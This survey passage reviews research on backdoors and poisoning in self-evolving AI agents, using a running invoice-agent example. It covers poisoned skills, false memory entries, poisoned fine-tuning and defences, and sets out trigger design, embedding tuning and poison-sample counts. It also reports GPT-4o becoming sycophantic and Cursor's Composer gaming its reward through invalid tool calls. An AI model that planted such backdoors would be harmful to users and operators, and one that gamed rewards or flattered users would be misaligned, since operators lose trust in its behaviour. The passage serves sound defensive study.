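The employee in this example can edit both the user's and the agent's parts of the trace. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* points out that PoisonedEvolution needs write access to the material the optimizer reads. A clerk who uses the hosted invoice agent doesn't have that access, because the operator's software records what the agent did. The clerk can poison a trace only by getting the agent to perform the harmful step.

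### An attacker who can only submit requests

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, August 2026) shows that poisoned traces can turn into saved skills. Its motivating example is an agent that manages an invoice workbook. When a request contains a certain phrase, the poisoned skill makes the agent complete the requested edit and also replace the supplier's payment account with the attacker's.

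The attacker in the Trajectory Backdoor Attack submits requests and sees the replies, but can't read or edit the traces or the skill. Each poisoned request includes worked examples in which the extra action is right when the trigger is present and wrong when it is absent. The request also gets the agent to write down the rule behind the examples before it starts the task. The trace then contains the rule in plain words and a demonstration of it, so the optimizer model doesn't have to infer it. The attacker repeats this across different tasks to make the rule look general, and also submits ordinary requests to show the agent behaving normally without the trigger.

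Luo and colleagues tested the attack on SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, using two sets of question-answering tasks and one set of spreadsheet tasks. Each run learned from 40 traces, half of them poisoned. They counted an attack as successful only when the agent completed the triggered task correctly and performed the exact extra action. The main results below used Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B as both agent and optimizer.

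| Method | Triggered success, SkillOpt | Triggered success, Trace2Skill | Accuracy on clean tasks, SkillOpt | Accuracy on clean tasks, Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 47.2% | 50.6% |
| Requests that only demonstrate the action | 6.1% | 18.3% | 46.7% | 37.2% |
| Requests that state the rule outright | 20.6% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| Trajectory Backdoor Attack | 45.6% | 51.1% | 43.9% | 45.6% |

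For comparison, the team also wrote the rule directly into a clean skill, which gave a triggered success rate of 51.7%. On Trace2Skill, submitting requests therefore worked almost as well as editing the file. Success rates were near 50% largely because the agent solved only about half of the triggered tasks. Among those it solved, it performed the extra action more than 90% of the time.

Clean accuracy fell by 3 points on SkillOpt (six of 180 answers) and 5 on Trace2Skill (nine of 180). An operator watching accuracy would probably attribute the drop to normal variation. SkillOpt's rule that a new version must score higher didn't keep the backdoor out either.

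The attack also worked with fewer poisoned traces. With five among 40, the success rate on SkillOpt was 39.4%. It peaked at 51.7% with 20 and fell to 37.8% when all 40 were poisoned, probably because the optimizer model then had no examples of when to leave the extra action out. The main results give 45.6% for 20 poisoned traces, although the set-up appears to be the same. The gap may arise because Luo and colleagues averaged some of these later tests over two runs instead of three, but it means we can conclude little from differences of a few points.

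The team then ran up to five more updates on SkillOpt, each with 40 fresh traces and no attack. The success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%. One would expect a backdoor to persist this way, because ordinary sessions don't contain the trigger and so give the optimizer model no evidence that the rule is wrong. Applying the attack after several clean updates, instead of before them, gave similar rates of 38.3% to 46.1%.

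Using a more capable model did not protect against the attack. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time on both programs, partly because the model solved more of the tasks. Using the safeguarded version of a model lowered the success rate from 53.9% to 43.3% for GPT-OSS-20B but raised it from 47.8% to 51.7% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The extra action in these tests was harmless, however. The agent added a line with an identifier to its answer or copied a code into a spreadsheet cell, and the trigger made this look like routine record-keeping. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether the agent would replace a payment account, which would look more suspicious. The poisoned requests would also look strange to anyone who read them, because each one includes a set of examples and asks for a rule unrelated to the task.

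### From a written rule to an action

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* tracks a planted rule from the skill file to the agent's behaviour, which Chen and colleagues did not do. It divides the attack into four stages. The optimizer must write the rule (Induction), the agent must load the skill that contains it (Activation) and obey the rule (Following), and obeying it must produce the result the attacker wants (Effect).

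Attacks failed at different stages. In one case, the optimizer treated the agent's odd output as correct formatting and wrote nothing about it. In another, the rule went into a skill for answering questions about tables, but the agent didn't load any skill when the trigger appeared. In a third, the agent loaded the skill but did not follow the rule. Chen and colleagues' 91% figure covers only the writing stage, so the share of trials that would have ended in harm is presumably lower.

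BadEvolve, the attack in this study, runs each attempt on a copy of the learning system, measures how far it gets, and has a language model rewrite the poisoned tasks to fix the stage that failed. In tests with Kimi-K2.5 on four skill-learning programs and three sets of tasks, it made the agent perform an added action on an average of 79.6% of triggered requests. A rerun of the Trajectory Backdoor Attack averaged 37.6%, with results ranging from 0% to 97.3%. A version that tuned the tasks using only the final success rate reached 27.8%.

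Luo and colleagues reported attack success rates of 65.0% on the spreadsheet tasks and 30.0% on one set of questions. With the same model and the same program, Trace2Skill, the rerun found 27.0% and 46.3%, although it counted successes more leniently because the answer no longer had to be correct. The two teams also used different numbers of clean tasks and different test questions, so the attack seems quite sensitive to its setting. Neither team's figures are a reliable estimate of the risk to a particular application.

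BadEvolve could also make agents give wrong answers, a more direct harm than adding a line of text. With a program called A-Evolve, the trigger made Kimi-K2.5 fail 80.0% of the table questions it otherwise got right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail 54.1%. With Trace2Skill and Kimi-K2.5, the figure was 34.0%. The attack worked because the false step looked like part of the method for solving the task.

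This attack takes more knowledge and access than a clerk would normally have. The study assumes that the attacker knows how the learning program works, has its training tasks, and can add 20 poisoned tasks to the 40 or 50 clean ones. But the attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Attacks tuned on three other models still succeeded 84.6% of the time on average against Kimi-K2.5.

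### How a skill hides its source

A reviewer who reads only the finished skill may miss what would have been obvious in the traces. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with 65 traces that described harmful actions as ordinary work, such as calling an external data transfer a backup. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the traces as malicious. After a program called SkillX turned them into skills, the same judge flagged only 11.4%.

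That comparison probably overstates the effect. SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 traces, about four per trace, and some of those skills may have contained only the harmless parts of a trace. The judge flagged about 30 skills, which could have come from as many as 30 different traces. A second program, Anything2Skill, produced roughly one skill per trace when it processed the traces as documents. The detection rate in that test fell from 100% to 44.4%, a smaller but more convincing drop.

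Part of the reason seems to be that the optimizer gives each skill a sensible name and description. The judge flagged 11 of 30 skills when Ying and colleagues showed it only the code, but only three when they included the names and descriptions.

They also deleted the poisoned traces to see whether the skills would still cause trouble. Of 25 tasks designed to set off the attack, ten did so before the deletion and eight afterwards, which the paper reports as 80% persistence. The skills sit in a separate library and don't depend on the traces once the program has written them, so the drop of two may well be noise. For the invoice operator, removing a dishonest clerk's sessions from the log therefore won't repair the skill. The operator would also have to delete the line or restore an earlier version of the file.

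Ying and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent's routing step selected a skill that either the judge or a list of suspicious patterns flagged. They didn't run the skills against live services, and they used a single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, for everything, so the results show how detection changes more reliably than how often an attack would do real damage.

### True lessons that don't generalize

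A trace can mislead an optimizer even if everything in it is correct. Suppose one of the invoice operator's suppliers delivers large orders in instalments. Its invoices never match the full purchase order, and the agent is right to accept them. If several sessions contain such cases, the optimizer may save a rule to accept mismatched totals from every supplier.

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of mistake into an attack. They wrote unusual problems with correct solutions whose methods fail on ordinary problems. They added to each a plausible warning that disaster would follow if the agent didn't use the method. With GPT-4o, the resulting rules led to an attack success rate of 59% on mathematics problems, 52% on medical questions and 72% on tool-use tasks, where the goal was to make the agent waste calls. Most of this success depended on the warnings, since the rates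 without them were 15%, 10% and 18%.

Most of these tests stored the rules as memory entries, but one used the skill module of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.4. In that test, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6% on the mathematics problems and from 93.1% to 69.4% on the medical questions. Drops that large would be hard for an operator to miss, and the attack has no trigger to limit them to certain inputs.

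The attack is hard to filter out, though, because the traces contain no false statements or malicious instructions. A language model that screened inputs and memories for harmful or incorrect content reduced the success rate of four other attacks to below 15%, but this one still succeeded 40% of the time on mathematics problems. Its main weakness is that it needs a high proportion of misleading cases. Wang and colleagues found little effect when these made up a small part of the batch, and the strongest effect when they made up all of it. Three such sessions among the invoice operator's 30 would probably do much less than three sessions of the kind Chen and colleagues used.

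### Whether a poisoned skill confirms itself

Once a harmful line is in the skill, the agent's later sessions may provide evidence in its favour. Suppose the invoice skill now includes an instruction to skip the purchase-order check for one supplier. Clerks at several client firms upload that supplier's invoices. The agent skips the check and says the invoices are ready to pay, and the clerks are happy with the quick answer. That night, the optimizer model receives successful sessions from honest users that all contain the attacker's step. After the attacker supplies the first few traces, the agent produces more by following the skill.

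Chen and colleagues raised this possibility but stopped after one cycle and didn't measure it. If it happens, it would also weaken defences that count independent supporters of a new rule, such as the gate they tried, which requires at least three users. The clerks are separate people with no connection to the attacker, but their sessions all reflect the same poisoned file.

The effect's strength would depend on how often the line applies. A line that affects every invoice would soon appear in most of the log. A backdoor for one rare supplier would leave few traces, but few sessions would contradict it. Luo and colleagues' five clean updates come closest to testing this, but those batches contained no attack traces and presumably no triggers. They show that a backdoor can survive without reinforcement, but they didn't test whether its own traces would strengthen it.

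A harmful rule can also produce evidence against itself. If the agent approves a false invoice, someone may eventually notice the missing money. But that could take weeks, and the accounts department would find out while the trace still showed the session as a success. To find out whether a rule helps, Chen and colleagues suggest recording which version of the skill produced each trace and testing the agent without the rule. None of these studies ran that test over repeated cycles, so it is unknown how quickly a poisoned skill can build up traces that seem to support it.

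## False memories carried into later sessions

A single document can create a false memory entry, whereas a poisoned skill usually takes several doctored traces because the optimizer looks for recurring patterns. Suppose a supplier's invoice includes a sentence saying that the client has approved a new bank account for future payments, and the invoice agent saves this as a fact. Three weeks later, another clerk asks where to send a payment to that supplier. The agent retrieves its note and gives the attacker's account number. The invoice is no longer in the prompt, so the clerk has no reason to connect it with the answer.

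An agent may act on a false memory weeks after the attack, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Ordinary prompt injection typically stops having an effect when the conversation ends, according to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the firm Conscia, in an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

### Three stages that must all succeed

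The agent must write the false entry, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The chance that the whole attack works is therefore a product:

P(attack) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

*Hidden in Memory*, a study of what it calls sleeper memory poisoning, measures each stage of the attack. When the aim was to change how GPT-5.5 behaved in conversation, the model wrote the false memory in 99.8% of cases. On related requests, the memory system retrieved 92% of these memories, and the retrieved memories shaped 54% of conversations. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.50, so the whole attack works about half the time on such requests.

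The last figure can be just as misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the attacker's action in 60% of tests once it had retrieved a relevant false memory. But it wrote only 6.5% of the memories meant to cause such actions. Multiplying the rates for writing, retrieval and action (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60) gives an overall success rate of about 4%.

These products are only estimates. For GPT-5.4 and harmful actions, the product is 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate reported for any model is 66%. The figures probably differ because the team tested the later stages on a shared pool of false memories, not just those each model wrote itself.

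### The sleeper memory study

The attacker in this study controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. They can't see the memory store or take part in the later conversation. The team paired documents from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. Of the 700 pairs, 500 were meant to change what the assistant said in conversation and 200 to change what it did with tools.

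To write the attack text, one language model proposed a reusable template, and another explained why it had failed on particular documents. The team also reworded the memories so that a search would find them. Many memory systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the entries closest to the user's request. The team scored each wording m by its average closeness to n likely requests:

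score(m) = (1/n) Σ cos(e(m), e(qᵢ))

Here e produces the embedding, qᵢ is one of the requests, and the cosine is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. An attacker can guess the requests without seeing the victim's memory. For example, anyone targeting an invoice agent knows that somebody will ask about payments.

When the model itself decided what to save, Kimi-K2.6 wrote 95.0% of the memories about conversation and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 64.2%. The rates fell to 78.8% for Kimi, 13.6% for Sonnet and 75.0% for GPT-5.5 when a separate program read the conversation and chose what to keep.

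The team tested 400 of the memories in new sessions without the original document. Half the requests were related to the memory and half were not. After retrieving the memory in tasks with tools, the models took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations on related tasks and 6% to 17% on unrelated ones. The false memories worked best when they looked like useful background for the task, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. Over all three stages, attacks with related requests succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversation tests and 3.0% to 66.0% of tool tests. With unrelated requests, attacks succeeded in no more than 5% of tests on any model.

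These results depended on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.5 wrote nearly every false memory in a harness modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer in harnesses that presented documents and memory tools the way Anthropic's or Google's products do. The team also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites, and 24 produced the false memory on both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose these 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the method works on real products, but not how often.

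### How an entry gets written

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways agents write to memory. An agent may save something on explicit instruction or under a standing rule in its system prompt to keep useful information. It may also summarize a long session before discarding the details, a step called compaction, or turn a completed task into a skill.

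The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 attack cases. It was run on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. The "used later" columns count only entries the agent had written, and they combine retrieval with action.

| What the attacker's text contains | Written, OpenClaw | Used later, OpenClaw | Written, HERMES | Used later, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
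| An instruction that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

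Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The sentence about a new bank account would count as a plausible false fact, a kind of attack that succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts on OpenClaw and more than 25% on HERMES.

Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the harness. HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent calls a search tool. The features that help HERMES remember useful things also help an attacker. Other models might give different rates, and in some test domains the payload was labeled untrusted, which a real email wouldn't be.

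### Whether the attacker needs access to the agent

In MINJA, an earlier attack, the attacker plants false records by chatting with the agent. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider this unrealistic for a personal assistant because the attacker would need the user's credentials. The objection is much weaker for an agent with shared memory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, point to workplace agents that keep one memory for everybody in a chat channel. The invoice operator would face the same problem if its clients shared a memory store, because a clerk at one firm could plant an entry that the agent retrieved for another. Separate stores would prevent this, but a supplier's invoice could still poison the store of the client that uploaded it.

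*MemPoison* also objects that MINJA needs a separate poisoned text for each targeted question and assumes that whatever the attacker says goes straight into memory. Many memory programs instead extract a few facts, rewrite them and discard the rest. MemPoison's method is designed to survive this process. It links the trigger and the false content in one statement so that the program will keep them together, and it makes the trigger look like a name because rewriting tends to preserve names. It reached success rates of up to 95%.

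The criticism comes from a paper that introduces a rival attack, so it deserves some caution. Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems. Three stored every payload, while Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, stored fewer. Selective storage therefore helps, but the five systems still stored about 98% of payloads on average.

### What happens over many sessions

Most memory experiments test one later session, but a real agent keeps working and adding to its memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In the usual set-up, the attacker adds text to one tool result in the first session and does nothing more. The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stayed within one of these areas.

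| Memory system | Attack text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that led to the attacker's action | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected after tuning the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
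| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

For the untuned text, multiplying the retrieval rate by the action rate gives the share of tasks affected. The calculation omits the storage rate because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the system stored nothing. The table also shows that a high storage rate doesn't guarantee a high retrieval rate, since Graphiti stored the text almost every time but rarely returned it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had kept the attack text word for word, but its search returned a list of related facts that didn't include it.

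A language model tuned the text by rewriting it repeatedly after trials on a copy of each memory system. With Letta, tuning raised retrieval by only about seven points, but it raised the share of retrievals the agent acted on from 24% to 64%.

Ordinary material already in memory offers some protection. When 31 mixed sequences started with an average of 48 harmless conversations in memory, the share of later tasks affected dropped to between 0% and 5.3%. Letta, which had been the most vulnerable to tuned text, had no affected tasks. But a fraudster may need to succeed only once, and with Memora the attack affected at least one task in 45% of runs, even though it affected only 5.3% of tasks overall.

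*MemoryDojo* also provides some evidence on whether a planted instruction can reinforce itself, which the skill studies left open. When an agent follows the instruction, its memory system records the action and may store the instruction again. In A-MEM, these later copies appeared in about 40% of the sessions that retrieved any of the attack text, and in 63% after tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies make an instruction look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but tuning also changed the wording, so we can't tell how much of the extra success came from the copies.

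### Defences and their cost

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to save memories that come from outside documents. *Hidden in Memory* used GEPA to write such an instruction, and it reduced the share of false memories written by Kimi-K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the attacker could adapt to the instruction, the rate rose to 64.6%. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 1.2% with the instruction and 15.2% after the attacker adapted. The models still saved what users directly asked them to save, so this defence seems to reduce their usefulness only slightly.

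Marking the boundaries of untrusted text helped against fake ratings but had mixed results against false memories. With a strict reminder added, GPT-5.5 still wrote 4.6% of the false memories, while GPT-5.4 wrote 69.6%.

Prompt injection detectors look for text that reads like a command, so they can miss a false statement that doesn't contain one. Dash and colleagues found that PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to screen inputs, caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs such as explicit commands or suspicious repetition, but only 42% of the rest. Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with a different model and found that it detected 85% of their payloads phrased as commands, but only 6% of those phrased as polite requests or statements of fact.

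Torres and colleagues also tested a defence designed for memory. They gave five agents a simulated week of office work, then attacked them through emails and calendar invitations in 16 scenarios. Without a defence, the attack altered the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time on average. Torres and colleagues describe this as the rate after retrieval, so it isn't clear whether the figure already accounts for memories the agents failed to retrieve.

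Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model judge each proposed memory before the agent saves it. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, the judge gives scores from 0 to 1, and fixed rules combine them:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

U is usefulness, calculated from likely future use (u) and reliability (r). V is vulnerability, which depends on the type of content (t) and how trustworthy its origin is (o). The agent saves the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction in an email from an untrusted sender has a type score of 1 and an origin score of 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the system rejects it. Contact information from the same sender has a type score of only 0.1, which lowers V to 0.08. If the judge rates the information as essential, U is at least 0.6 even when its reliability score is zero, so a supplier's false contact details could pass. This level did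 let through most of the politely worded attacks.

At the strictest level, a model judges whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour and rejects it if the risk is too high. A second model then checks whether the attack has manipulated the first. With three of the four models, this reduced the share of false memories saved to an average of 15%, but Llama 3.1 8B still let through 77%. Adding a check at retrieval brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama.

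The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. On A-Mem, the memory system Torres and colleagues discuss in most detail, agreement with reference answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and the agent's choice of tools hardly changed. An operator would also have to pay for up to two extra model calls for every proposed entry and more at retrieval. The team tested usefulness on its own simulated week, which may have missed other losses. The attackers in the team's tests also didn't know about the defence, and Kimi's rise from 6.2% to 64.6% shows how much that knowledge can matter.

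### Outside the laboratory

MemoryTrap, the flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Anthropic's Claude Code, let an installed dependency poison the coding agent's memory. The attack bypassed the first of the three stages. It did not need to persuade the model to save anything, because a script in the dependency overwrote the memory files directly. Claude Code placed the first 200 lines of such a file in its system prompt, where the model treated them as trusted instructions. The script also changed the developer's settings to turn automatic memory back on at each launch, even if the developer had disabled it.

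In Cisco's demonstration, the poisoned agent recommended putting a secret access key directly into a source file, gave no warning and offered to set up the files. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any script running with the user's permissions, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This boundary is reasonable in that such a script could do plenty of other damage, but a poisoned memory can keep influencing the agent long after the installation. The fix reduced the authority of the memory files, although a malicious script can presumably still edit them.

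Idan Habler, one of the researchers, warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory could spread to other users and agents. Cisco's published demonstration shows a poisoned memory persisting across one developer's projects and sessions, but not spreading between users.

The clearest evidence of attempts in ordinary use comes from marketing. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found links to AI assistants containing 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons offering to summarize a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the companies were in health and finance, and one sold security products. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers,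 and many may have used free tools that generate such links.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many assistants saved the recommendation or later acted on it. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

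## Fine-tuning on poisoned logs

The invoice operator can open its skill file, find a bad line and delete it. It can't do this with a model fine-tuned on its log, because training changes a very large number of weights by small amounts and mixes the effect of one poisoned session with the effects of all the others.

### From a session to a training example

A trace contains most of what a training example needs. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt and the answer the model should give, and training makes that answer more likely. The operator might keep the sessions that clerks rated well and use the agent's own replies as the answers. Preference tuning also uses the ratings, making answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and a reward signal scores them. User ratings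 can form part of that signal.

A common shortcut called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a table of original weights, A and B are the two much smaller tables that training adjusts, r (the rank) sets their size, and α sets the strength of the correction they produce. An operator who holds these files could discard the whole correction but could not remove only the part that came from one clerk's sessions.

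With hosted fine-tuning, the operator doesn't hold the model's files. It uploads the examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the operator receives a model name to put in its requests. The commands in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* let a customer manage training jobs and checkpoints (saved versions of the model), but only by name. As with a poisoned skill, deleting the bad sessions from the log does not repair a poisoned model. The operator has to return to an earlier version or retrain without those sessions.

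### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes as models and their training data grow, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that an attacker would need more poisoned documents for larger models because they train on more text.

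The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. To each model's training data it added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

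With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

The study's smaller experiments are more relevant to an operator fine-tuning on its log. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API so that a trigger would make it answer English questions in German. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of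 the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

The team fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, reaching 80% takes about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. The team reports higher numbers, 50 to 90, so the curve is more reliable for showing how little the size of the training set matters than for estimating how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

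Clean examples dilute a backdoor so weakly probably because they don't contain the trigger, which is also why clean updates left a planted rule in a skill. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, also describes small numbers of poisoned examples as often determining whether such attacks work.

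The invoice operator collects 600 sessions a day, or 18,000 a month. A clerk who contributes three poisoned sessions a day supplies 90 of those, or 0.5%. If the operator waited three months to collect a larger training set, which might seem safer, the clerk would have time to supply 270.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training settings. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights. Later training on clean examples can also weaken the attack. When the poisoned examples all came at the start, about 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero. In another test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor, but these were German questions with English answers, written to counter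 the exact behaviour the team had planted. An operator who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write such examples, and a clerk who keeps contributing poisoned logs can restore the backdoor after it has been weakened.

In all these experiments the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. Someone who can edit the log could do that, but a clerk can only write the request and rate the answer.

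### Votes as training data

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with only the clerk's powers. They mainly used a form of preference tuning called KTO, which learns from single votes and minimizes this quantity, averaged over the examples:

L = 1 − σ(fβ(r − z₀))

f is the vote, +1 or −1. r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. β here sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After a thumbs-up, training lowers L by raising r, which means making the answer more likely. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true.

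The attacker still has to get the model to write the false statement. To do this, the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one whenever it appears. This worked often enough, producing the false statement 43% of the time with GPT-5 and 68% with Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main results.

The team simulated the votes instead of collecting them from a live product. Of 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. Before training, Zephyr chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it chose the claim in 51%, or 65% when the attacker had also included the target question in the poisoned prompts. Guessing would produce about 50%, so the attack without the target question may have removed the model's preference for the correct answer without creating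 one for the false claim. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%, and it still reached 73% when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones.

On open-ended questions, which are closer to real use, the results differed between the planted security flaw and the invented facts. After the standard attack with 200 examples, the model wrote code with the flaw in 60% of its answers but never repeated the invented facts. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated them in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it could already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, votes would be a poor way to plant a supplier's false account number in the invoice agent, but a better way to make it approve invoices without checking the purchase order.

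The attack was also much weaker with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers. The rate of choosing the poisoned option rose by about 11 points in two-option questions, and the option appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, which seems to overstate them. They tested only models with about 7 billion parameters, and a commercial provider may filter votes in ways they couldn't reproduce.

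### When honest votes went wrong

User ratings contributed to an unwanted change in ChatGPT without any attacker being involved. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. On this account, which OpenAI called an early assessment, the ratings were one cause among several. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in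 GPT-4o* (2025).

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in them. An operator who tests a fine-tuned model on ratings from the same users could make the same mistake.

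On Sunday night, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which took effect quickly and reduced the harm. On Monday it began replacing the weights, which took about 24 hours and was possible because it still had the previous version.

### Training on live users every few hours

Some companies now retrain much more often than that. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on its users' behaviour and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science), describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result.

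In a comparison on live users, the agent's code edits remained in place 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit flaws in Cursor's data processing. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training reinforced this behavior. The model also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it scored sessions.

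Jackson and colleagues don't discuss malicious users. Cursor's approach has some natural protection, because its training signal is noisy and needs large batches, and because faking a surviving edit takes more effort than faking a vote. But nobody can read billions of tokens in five hours, so Cursor must rely on automatic tests to catch attacks. Cursor does have the model's weights, which lets it keep old versions and compare them directly, since the later Composer 2 started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

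### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning on a log can change a model in an unwanted way even if the log contains no suspicious text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

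Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting from the same weights. When they do, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved, so the student acquires the trait too. In their tests, the effect nearly vanished when the two started from different models.

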